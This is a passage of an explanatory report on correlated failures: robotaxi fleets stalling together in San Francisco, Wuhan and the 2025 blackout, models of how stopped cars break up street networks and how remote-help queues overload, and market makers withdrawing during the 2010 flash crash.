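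More Cruise cars stalled near the festival itself. A police officer took control of one and drove it out of the way but could not move the others, and the street had to close. Cruise acknowledged that field staff had moved several of the cars there because the data lag and the crowds had slowed the remote advisers.

Four days before the North Beach jam, city officials had described the same difficulty in a presentation, City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). It listed the people involved in clearing a stalled car, including police, traffic officers, and the company's customer service and field staff. A human driver who stops in front of a fire engine can respond to a wave. The officials argued that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot were much faster than the substitutes available with an automated car.

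### Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive calls about Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis (Luobo Kuaipao in China) blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Wuhan has Baidu's largest Chinese robotaxi fleet, with more than 1,000 fully driverless cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Baidu's staff. Early the next morning, the police said that nobody had been hurt and that a system failure was the suspected cause.

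The police statement didn't include a total. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, which Reuters cited in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). A Chinese article published 100 days later gives a range of 80 to 100. A hundred cars would be a tenth of the thousand-car fleet, but the reports don't include how many cars were on the road that evening. If most of them were, the Wuhan incident affected only part of the active fleet, and the beta-factor model excludes partial events of this kind.

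Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that others stood in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. These stops are hard to defend even for one car, since the vehicle in J3016's motorway example leaves the active lanes before stopping. The number of cars was therefore only part of the problem in Wuhan, where about a hundred stopped on the same evening.

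Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the problem to a "network issue". The doors would open, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. It could evidently still drive, so the fault had not permanently disabled its steering or motor.

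Other passengers waited very different lengths of time to reach support. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), said that his car turned a corner and stopped, and that its screen promised staff within about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent in a dozen or so seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. Another said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). One would expect waits to vary this much if a support team staffed for isolated breakdowns received a hundred at once, although Baidu has not published its staffing or call records.

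Accounts differ on whether there were collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents or injuries. Wang mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and The Next Web describes a clip that appeared to show a collision on a highway. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the incident, says there were several rear-end collisions. The police statement ruled out injuries, but minor collisions could still have happened. EFE's claim that there were no accidents is hard to reconcile with the videos, unless they were misleading or showed something else.

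### What is known about the cause in Wuhan

The official finding, "system failure", is preliminary. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu still had not.

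The press has been less cautious. Both ifeng articles treat a fault in Baidu's cloud as fact, though neither cites an investigation. The longer one adds that the cars lost their connection to the cloud and then carried out a minimal-risk stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped simultaneously. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a faulty software update or a bad map file could also stop many cars at once while leaving the network intact. An unnamed industry source suggested that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check, and compared the stoppage to that of Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

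The best evidence for a network fault is that Baidu's recorded message and the customer service agent both mentioned one to passengers. But support staff may repeat whatever explanation they have, and "network" could mean the mobile network, Baidu's servers or the software that connects them. The number of cars and the timing make a common cause almost certain, but its nature has not been established.

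### The freeze on permits

In April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Its unnamed sources said that three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety monitoring. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, and the ministries did not comment.

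The freeze capped the number of cars that could stop together but left existing fleets on the road. Only Baidu's Wuhan service shut down. Two rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were running normally.

Bloomberg reported on 23 July that regulators had gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had noticed Apollo Go cars on the streets again since early July, some with safety drivers. By August people could book rides in three outer districts, away from the busiest central roads. Regulators let the industry resume its growth before the public had learned why the cars had stopped, though regulators may know more than they have published.

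### The events compared

| Event | Trigger | Fallback | Cars | Duration | What the cars blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 18 May 2022 | Loss of contact with the whole fleet | Stop in the street (Cruise: cars moved over) | Whole fleet, number not reported | 20 minutes without contact | Streets, not specified |
| San Francisco, 28 June 2022 | Loss of contact with a server | Stop in the lane | Nearly 60, up to 20 in one place | 90 minutes across the city, about two hours at one corner | A downtown junction, crossings, a street near Golden Gate Park |
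| North Beach, 11 August 2023 | Disputed: phone network, or a pedestrian and then a slow network | Stop and wait for remote advice | About 10 | About 15 minutes | Two narrow streets |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | "System failure", details undisclosed | Stop in the lane with hazard lights | At least 100 | Nearly two hours for one passenger | Lanes on main and elevated roads |

In three of the four events, the cars probably stopped because of something they shared. North Beach may be the exception, but the shared network still made that event worse. No source reports a death or serious injury from any of the four. The harm was mostly delays, trapped passengers and blocked access.

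### How many stopped cars cut a street network?

The best-known attempt to calculate the effect of many cars stopping at once comes from physics. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) imagined an attack that disables many internet-connected cars at the same moment. Their calculation starts once the cars have stopped, so it doesn't depend on whether the cause was malicious. One of the ways they list that cars could be disabled is a fallback, in which a car's own software detects a problem and stops the car.

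The first simulations stopped some of the cars at random on a three-lane road, and the remaining drivers changed lanes to get past where they could. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the simulations and kept moving slowly in the rest, with almost no cases in between. The outcome depended on how many cars had stopped per kilometre of lane and hardly at all on how many others were on the road.

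This pattern suggested *percolation*, the formation of a continuous chain from randomly scattered pieces. Stopped cars close a road when they form a chain from one side to the other. Two of them in neighbouring lanes are links in such a chain if a third car can't squeeze between them, which the model takes to mean that their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road (twice the 7 metres that a car occupies in dense traffic). Let s be that distance, L the length of the road, ℓ the number of lanes and n the number of stopped cars in each lane. The chance that two randomly placed cars in neighbouring lanes form a link is

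q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

and the chance that the road closes is

P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ − 1)]^(n^ℓ)

A chain across ℓ lanes needs ℓ − 1 links, so a set of cars with one from each lane forms a barrier with probability q^(ℓ − 1). There are n^ℓ such sets, and the formula gives the chance that at least one forms a barrier, treating the sets as independent.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, q is about 0.028. The probability that stopped cars close the road is 3 per cent with one car in each lane, 22 per cent with three and 64 per cent with six. Going from one car per lane to three raises the risk about eightfold because the number of pairs grows with the square of n, the number of cars per lane. On a three-lane road, the risk is only 15 per cent with six cars per lane, but it grows roughly with the cube of n.

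On a single-lane road, ℓ − 1 is zero, no links are necessary, and one stopped car closes the road with certainty.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. For a given density of stopped cars, they randomly closed streets, with each street's probability of closure depending on its length and number of lanes. They measured the largest group of junctions that drivers could still travel between. At around 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, this group had shrunk to about the size of the second largest, which means that the island's street network had broken into separate pieces. At 20, almost every street was closed. Access to hospitals and fire stations was nearly complete up to a density of about 10, and fell steeply once the network broke up.

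A density of 13 corresponds to about a tenth of all the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30 per cent of those present in moderate traffic. Records for all of New York City show at most about 30 accidents at the same time, so independent breakdowns have never come close to the threshold, and only a common cause could plausibly reach it. The paper suggests dividing the cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks that each carry 5 per cent of the connected cars, the failure of any one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of breaking up the city's street network.

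### Why ten cars can be enough

Current robotaxi fleets are too small to reach the Manhattan threshold. In the model, more than 95 per cent of the island's street segments stayed open with up to about 2,500 stopped cars. Wuhan's fleet is less than half that size, and FintecDaily puts Baidu's service area there at 3,000 square kilometres, far larger than Manhattan. A hundred cars scattered over it would average one per 30 square kilometres. The fleet covered by the CPUC's August 2023 decision numbered about 500, according to Government Technology. Ordinary cars are far more numerous, and each of the four largest manufacturers accounts for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. If all the cars of one maker stopped during rush hour, the chance of disruption across the city would be more than 40 per cent in the model.

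Streets can close long before a city reaches the threshold at which its road network breaks apart. In one run, 2,500 stopped cars left the island as a whole well connected, but by chance they closed more than 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

Real robotaxis also don't stop at random places. Vivek and colleagues spread the stopped cars evenly. They checked their formula against recorded positions of real vehicles on a motorway, but still chose at random which of them to stop. Robotaxis gather where people want rides. Cruise said the festival had concentrated its cars in a congested area, and in North Beach they queued behind one another on streets where a single car could block the lane. If the ten cars stood along 400 metres of one-lane street (a guess, since no source gives the length), their density there was 25 per kilometre of lane, almost twice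 the Manhattan threshold, even though the average for the whole city was close to zero.

The 2019 calculation also ignores the queue that builds over time behind a closed road, because it counts roads only as open or closed. In Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), co-author Peter Yunker said that including these queues would probably lower the number of cars needed significantly. He also expected cities without a regular grid to fare worse, because they have fewer alternative routes. A follow-up abstract, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, therefore calls the team's estimate that stalling 20 per cent of cars would freeze Manhattan an upper bound.

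*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) models how a queue spreads from closed roads. The simplest version is a grid of 80 one-lane roads, each 200 metres long, with one road closed in the middle. At first the closure affects about 6 per cent of trips. The cars on those trips join the queue, and every 25 of them fill another road, which affects more trips, until the whole grid locks. Closing half the roads at the start blocks about 90 per cent of trips immediately.

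Applying the same method to Boston shows that the results depend heavily on the place. Vivek used phone records of rush-hour journeys and assumed that everyone took the fastest route. One junction carried 10 per cent of all routes, and the busiest 5 per cent of junctions carried almost 80 per cent. After closures at the most important junctions, half the city's road space filled with stationary cars within two to four hours. Closing more than 5 per cent of the junctions did not speed this up.

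These figures are probably too pessimistic for a short stall. The equation assumes that nobody removes the original obstruction and that every driver whose route is closed joins the queue, but real drivers turn round, take another road or, like Hu, mount the kerb. The North Beach jam ended after about 15 minutes, before a queue could spread far. A two-hour stop at a busy junction in rush hour would give a queue much more time to spread, so the speed of recovery matters as much as the number of cars.

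A much larger study supports the emphasis on location. In *Resilient by Design*, Boeing and Ha (2024) simulated more than 2.4 billion trips across over 8,000 urban areas in 178 countries, with disruptions that represented floods, earthquakes and targeted attacks. Losing the junctions that lie on the most routes severely impaired the street network. The simulations did not include robotaxis. A stopped robotaxi may leave a lane open where a flood would not, but on a one-lane street it also blocks the road.

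## Why did a power cut leave Waymo cars waiting for human help?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of robotaxis in the area. Many stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Unlike the cars in Cruise's outages, which had lost contact with the company, Waymo's cars could still send questions to staff, but more arrived than the staff could answer promptly.

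At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) released a count of stops and a timeline in a written filing to the CPUC. The figures are the company's own, but they are far more detailed than anything Baidu has released about Wuhan.

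### From dark signals to a suspended service

Some traffic signals failed as early as noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began returning cars to their depot because its own buildings had also lost power. At about 5 pm the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

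The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. More signals may have failed by then, and evening traffic and nightfall may have made the junctions harder to judge.

Text messages obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, in an article carried by Mass Transit (2026), show that at 5:46 pm the mayor, Daniel Lurie, told Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). At 8:24 pm Mawakana texted that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear, and that her staff had cleared them before 7 pm.

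Roughly 55 minutes therefore passed between the surge and the suspension. Suspending the service stops new trips, but a car already waiting in a junction for human help still needs a response or someone to move it.

### Ask, then wait

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Sometimes, particularly in a blackout, a car sends a request to Waymo's remote assistance staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for their answer. The staff advise the car but do not steer it.

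Asking staff for confirmation before entering a junction is a reasonable fallback for one car, because the answer normally comes within seconds and entering at the wrong moment could cause a crash. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, says that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the power cut led many cars to ask at once, and they all relied on the same staff.

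Where a Waymo car waits depends on why it has no answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo wrote that a car that can't keep a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. A car that had a good connection but was still waiting for an answer could remain at the junction. If both descriptions are right, a complete loss of contact might have left some cars in better places than the overload did.

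Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, describes a broader rule in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If a remote specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. This covers an overloaded help desk as well as a lost connection. But it is a design requirement, and Aurora offers no evidence of how its lorries would behave if many had to do this at once.

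Before Waymo explained the delays, Smith suggested three possible causes. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have lacked a good system for handling more requests than its staff could answer. The filing confirms an overload but doesn't show how well Waymo managed the queue. The order in which staff answer requests can make the delay worse. If three robotaxis are in line and staff first answer the two at the back, neither can move until the one in front does. Smith noticed in images of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others.

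### Counting stops and cars

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says the car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of these. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, which was sometimes parked out of traffic.

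Some accounts mistakenly report the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused ones. Waymo had little more than half that many cars in the area. The average was just under two stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Wang's (2026) report for the television station KGO, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly describes the figure as a number of stoppages.

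Waymo gives reasons why even 1,593 may overstate the problem with dark signals. The count may include cars held up by congestion, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle in front. Waymo also says it can't determine whether each car needed help unless an expert reviews every stop. These are fair objections to using the count to measure how often the fallback occurred. They are less persuasive as objections to using it to measure harm, because a robotaxi stuck behind a stalled one is part of the same jam even if it never sent a request for help.

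The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted. If the average was three minutes, the cars stood still for about 80 hours, and if it was 30 minutes, they stood still for about 800 hours. City officials asked how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, but Waymo's representatives declined to tell them, according to SFCTA. Without the durations, nobody outside the company can tell whether the stops were many brief delays or a much more serious obstruction.

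### The city's evidence and Waymo's reply

On 2 March 2026 a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the Department of Emergency Management, said that her dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed remote assistance, so the hotline crews used to get stalled cars moved was slowest when the most cars needed moving.

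SFCTA says at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also counts at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by emergency crews. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks handled 62 retrievals and emergency crews handled two more. Both counts are close to the 4 per cent implied by the filing.

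The cars also stopped in groups. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. It also reports that emergency calls rose by 40 per cent, but the blackout itself could have caused most of that rise, so the figure is poor evidence about the robotaxis.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and accepted responsibility for what it called communication gaps. It had earlier pointed out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

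The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But dividing the 1,593 stops by 7,000 doesn't give a failure rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with signals, and a car that waited 20 minutes at a signal may still have crossed it successfully. Waymo is probably right about the gridlock, since traffic would have been slow even without robotaxis, although nobody has published an estimate of how much they added. Whatever the main cause of the congestion, one badly placed car could have delayed the ambulance.

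### A queue for twenty helpers

A simple model shows how a help desk that easily keeps up with requests on most days can be overwhelmed within minutes. The numbers below are invented, so the model illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct what happened at Waymo.

Suppose there are N cars and c helpers. Each car drives for an average of T minutes, sends a request for help, waits until a helper is free, and then needs S minutes of that helper's time. Mathematicians call this a *finite-source queue* because the requests come from a fixed number of cars, and a car that is already waiting can't send another.

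If no car had to wait, each would ask once every T + S minutes. The helpers can answer c/S requests a minute, so they keep up on average as long as

N/(T + S) < c/S

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 human helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute on average. If each car asks for help once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive every minute, and the helpers can answer 20. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, only about one in 20 has to wait. The average wait across all requests, including those answered immediately, is less than a second.

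Now suppose a blackout makes every car request help once per five minutes of driving. At first, well over 100 requests arrive each minute, but the helpers still answer only 20, so the queue grows. It stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests. The system settles when 100 cars are still moving, since they produce exactly 20 requests a minute. Another 20 cars are with a helper, and the remaining 680 are waiting. Since 20 cars leave the queue each minute, each car waits about 34 minutes for a helper, who then takes one minute to answer.

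While the helpers are fully occupied, the average wait W is

W = (N × S)/c − S − T

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars with a helper | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 787 | 13 | Almost none | Under a second |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 20 | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 20 | 480 | 24 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 20 | 680 | 34 minutes |

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, which keeps the helpers busy about two-thirds of the time. They reach their limit when requests rise by only about half, to one per 39 minutes. The queue forms so quickly that ten minutes after the blackout starts, about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still.

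Doubling the number of helpers to 40 cuts the wait from 34 minutes to 14, but keeping up with the requests takes more than 130. Answering faster shortens the wait more. If each request took ten seconds of a helper's time instead of a minute, the original 20 helpers would still fall behind, but the average wait would be only 90 seconds. The wait therefore depends mostly on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes.

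### Waymo's actual staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per agent, close to the 40 in the example. The figure dates from 17 February, and Waymo has not published the number on duty during the blackout. KQED reports that the company employs 70 remote operators, but the total must be larger, since the 70 are only those on duty at one time.

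The agents form a shared pool. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, about half work in the United States and half in the Philippines, and an agent who has answered one car becomes available to the next, wherever it is. Pooling helps when trouble hits only one city, because agents who would otherwise be serving Phoenix or Los Angeles can answer San Francisco. But each type of request needs an agent certified for it. Even if all 70 agents served only the 800 cars in the example, about 380 cars would wait between five and six minutes. The real agents also had to serve the rest of the fleet, which at the time exceeded 2,500 cars.

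Waymo's system is probably more robust than the example in two respects. According to the letter, a request takes only seconds on average to be answered, including the agent's work, and the car resolves the great majority of its questions itself before an agent replies. But on 20 December, too few cars resolved their own questions in time to prevent a backlog.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars seek remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close Waymo's remote agents are to their limit on a normal day.

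At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether a city in an emergency should depend on operators in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference, and that the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match it. Jain is probably right about location, because the typical one-way transmission time from abroad is about a quarter of a second, according to the letter, which is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

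Waymo plans its staffing from the city, the time of day and the expected number of trips and miles. These forecasts should account for a busy Friday evening, when many cars happen to need help for separate reasons, but they are much less useful for a power cut, when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

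### The fixes

By the end of January Waymo had made two changes to shorten the queue. An internal alert now tells staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat a dark signal as part of a wider outage and need fewer confirmations. Jain told the hearing that in a regional outage cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

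In the example, the second change is far more effective than extra staff. If the message to the cars cut each car's requests from one every five minutes back to one an hour, 20 helpers would again be enough. The alert helps because managers have little time to notice a queue that forms in ten minutes. On 20 December, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service. But an alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly, and Waymo has not said at what point it would now take cars off the road.

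With fewer confirmations, remote agents have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. The effect on safety depends on how often they used to catch one, which Waymo has not disclosed. Agents also make mistakes themselves. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent had given it incorrect information. Marking a whole region also means that every car there acts on the same false information if staff mark the wrong area or leave the mark in place after the lights come back. The danger is probably small, because the cars' cameras can still see a working signal.

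Waymo also described changes to its emergency support, including more training for hotline dispatchers and a system for deciding which problems staff handle first. Its representatives would not say how many staff it had added for surges, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, as the emergency and fire departments had recommended. From July 2026, a state law required operators to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

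The changes address the cause that Waymo identified and, judging by the arithmetic, should help. Waymo does not appear to have published results from a later blackout of similar size, so the evidence for the changes is still mainly the company's own description.

### A jam with a different cause

On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, attributes this to traffic, large crowds and unexpected road closures, which left the cars with nowhere to go. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some cars, and tow trucks later removed others.

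The cars were near one another here too, but a shortage of remote helpers does not seem to have caused the jam. A car with people in front of it and traffic behind cannot move even if a helper answers promptly, and a human driver would also have been stuck. Unlike a human driver, though, the cars whose batteries ran out could not leave once the road cleared, and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Sensible precautions against this differ from those for a blackout, and include keeping cars away from the event or recalling them while they still have enough charge.

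*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis could not get through streets flooded by a November storm and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo temporarily paused its service in the city. A message about dark signals would not have helped these cars. Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, the company paused its rides across the Bay Area in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Parking the fleet before the streets flood keeps the cars from stopping in them, but it leaves passengers without the service. It also requires advance warning, which Waymo would not have before a substation fire.

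## What happens to a market when its market makers withdraw together?

A market maker earns the difference between the price at which it buys and the price at which it sells. Its program might offer to buy a share at $39.99 and to sell one at $40.01, making two cents each time it does both. If it falls back by cancelling its quotes, it does harm only because other traders can no longer trade with it, unlike a stopped robotaxi, which blocks other cars.

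### Why a quoting program pauses

The profit of two cents a share is small compared with the risk. Suppose a market maker has bought 10,000 shares at $39.99 and hopes to resell them at $40.01, for a profit of $200. If the price falls by 1 per cent first, the market maker loses about $4,000, as much as it would earn from 20 such trades. Designers therefore cap the program's *inventory*, the shares or contracts it has bought and not yet sold. When the program reaches the cap, it stops buying, but it can still sell.

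Faster traders are another danger, because they can take an outdated quote before its owner changes it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) measured this in a US futures market. A small group of very fast accounts made about 34 per cent of all purchases at the lowest price on offer, but 58 per cent of those made just before that price rose. A slower market maker is thus most likely to sell just before the price rises. Leaving quotes in place costs more when prices jump more often.

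A sudden jump may also be an error in the data. After the crash of 6 May 2010, staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked trading firms why they had paused. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the firms' answers, which included possible bad data, limits on risk and positions, the day's profits and losses, and the volume of orders their systems had to process. The firms also worried that exchanges might cancel some of their trades. Many types of security were falling together, and some firms feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about and their strategies were not built to handle.

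Each of these is a sensible trigger for one firm. But the firms watch the same prices, often through the same data feeds, so a sharp price move can set off many of their triggers within seconds, even if the firms share no software.

### How a $40 share can sell for a cent

An exchange's *order book* lists the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell. The table shows the buying side for an invented share before and after most market makers withdraw.

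| Price offered by buyers | Shares wanted, normally | Shares wanted, after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| $39.99 | 600 | 0 |
| $39.98 | 800 | 0 |
| $39.90 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $38.00 | 3,000 | 100 |
| $30.00 | 5,000 | 100 |
| $0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is a *stub quote*, a placeholder at a price where nobody expects to trade. In 2010, a market maker with a formal duty to quote on both sides could meet that duty by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000.

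Suppose an investor sends a *market order* to sell 1,000 shares at once at whatever price is available. In the normal book, 600 shares sell at $39.99 and 400 at $39.98. The investor receives $39,986, which is $4 less than if every share had sold at the best price. In the depleted book, the same order sells 100 shares at each of the three best prices and the remaining 700 at one cent. The investor receives $10,797, and the latest published share price is $0.01.

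A *limit order*, which sets a minimum price, would have prevented this. With a limit of $39, the investor would have sold 100 shares and kept 900. But many small investors use *stop-loss orders*, which typically become market orders once the price falls to a chosen level. A stop-loss is itself a fallback, and it works as intended only if there are still buyers when it is triggered. In a depleted book, one absurd price can trigger more stop-loss orders, which then sell at absurd prices too.

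The harm can also go unnoticed until most of the market makers have withdrawn. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 300 shares within ten cents of the normal price. After six withdraw, the remaining four still offer to buy 1,200 shares, so an order to sell 1,000 can be filled within ten cents of the normal price. After a seventh withdraws, the offers cover only 900 shares, and the last 100 in the order have to sell at whatever lower bids remain.

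### The crash of 6 May 2010

Prices were already falling that day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the main official account, which CFTC and SEC staff published in September 2010, begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

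Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure to the share market. The fast traders then began trading contracts with one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 pm, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

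This mattered because the fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume. On the preceding three days, an average of about 2.4 million contracts had changed hands in 405 minutes of trading. At 9 per cent of that volume, the program would have sold roughly 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, about five times as fast. Much of the volume on 6 May came from traders trying to get rid of the same contracts, whereas the program's designers had presumably treated heavy volume as a sign that the market could absorb more.

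By 2:45:28 pm, buyers' orders in the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds. After the pause, the price steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) kept falling. Many firms' programs had paused by then, and their staff had to decide whether to resume. Some firms quoted less attractive prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and others stopped bidding altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes set far from the market price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, according to the CFTC and SEC, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away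 from their 2:40 pm prices. Some were at a cent or less, and others were at $100,000 because some securities had also run out of ordinary sell offers.

These trades were exceptional even in those 20 minutes, when over 98 per cent of all shares traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more were exchange-traded funds, which suggests that investors may have used these funds widely for cheap hedges and stop-loss orders.

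By 3:08 pm the E-mini had regained almost all of its loss, and most securities were back at realistic prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, so someone who had sold a $40 share for a cent got it back, but someone who had sold it for $20 did not.

### Rival explanations

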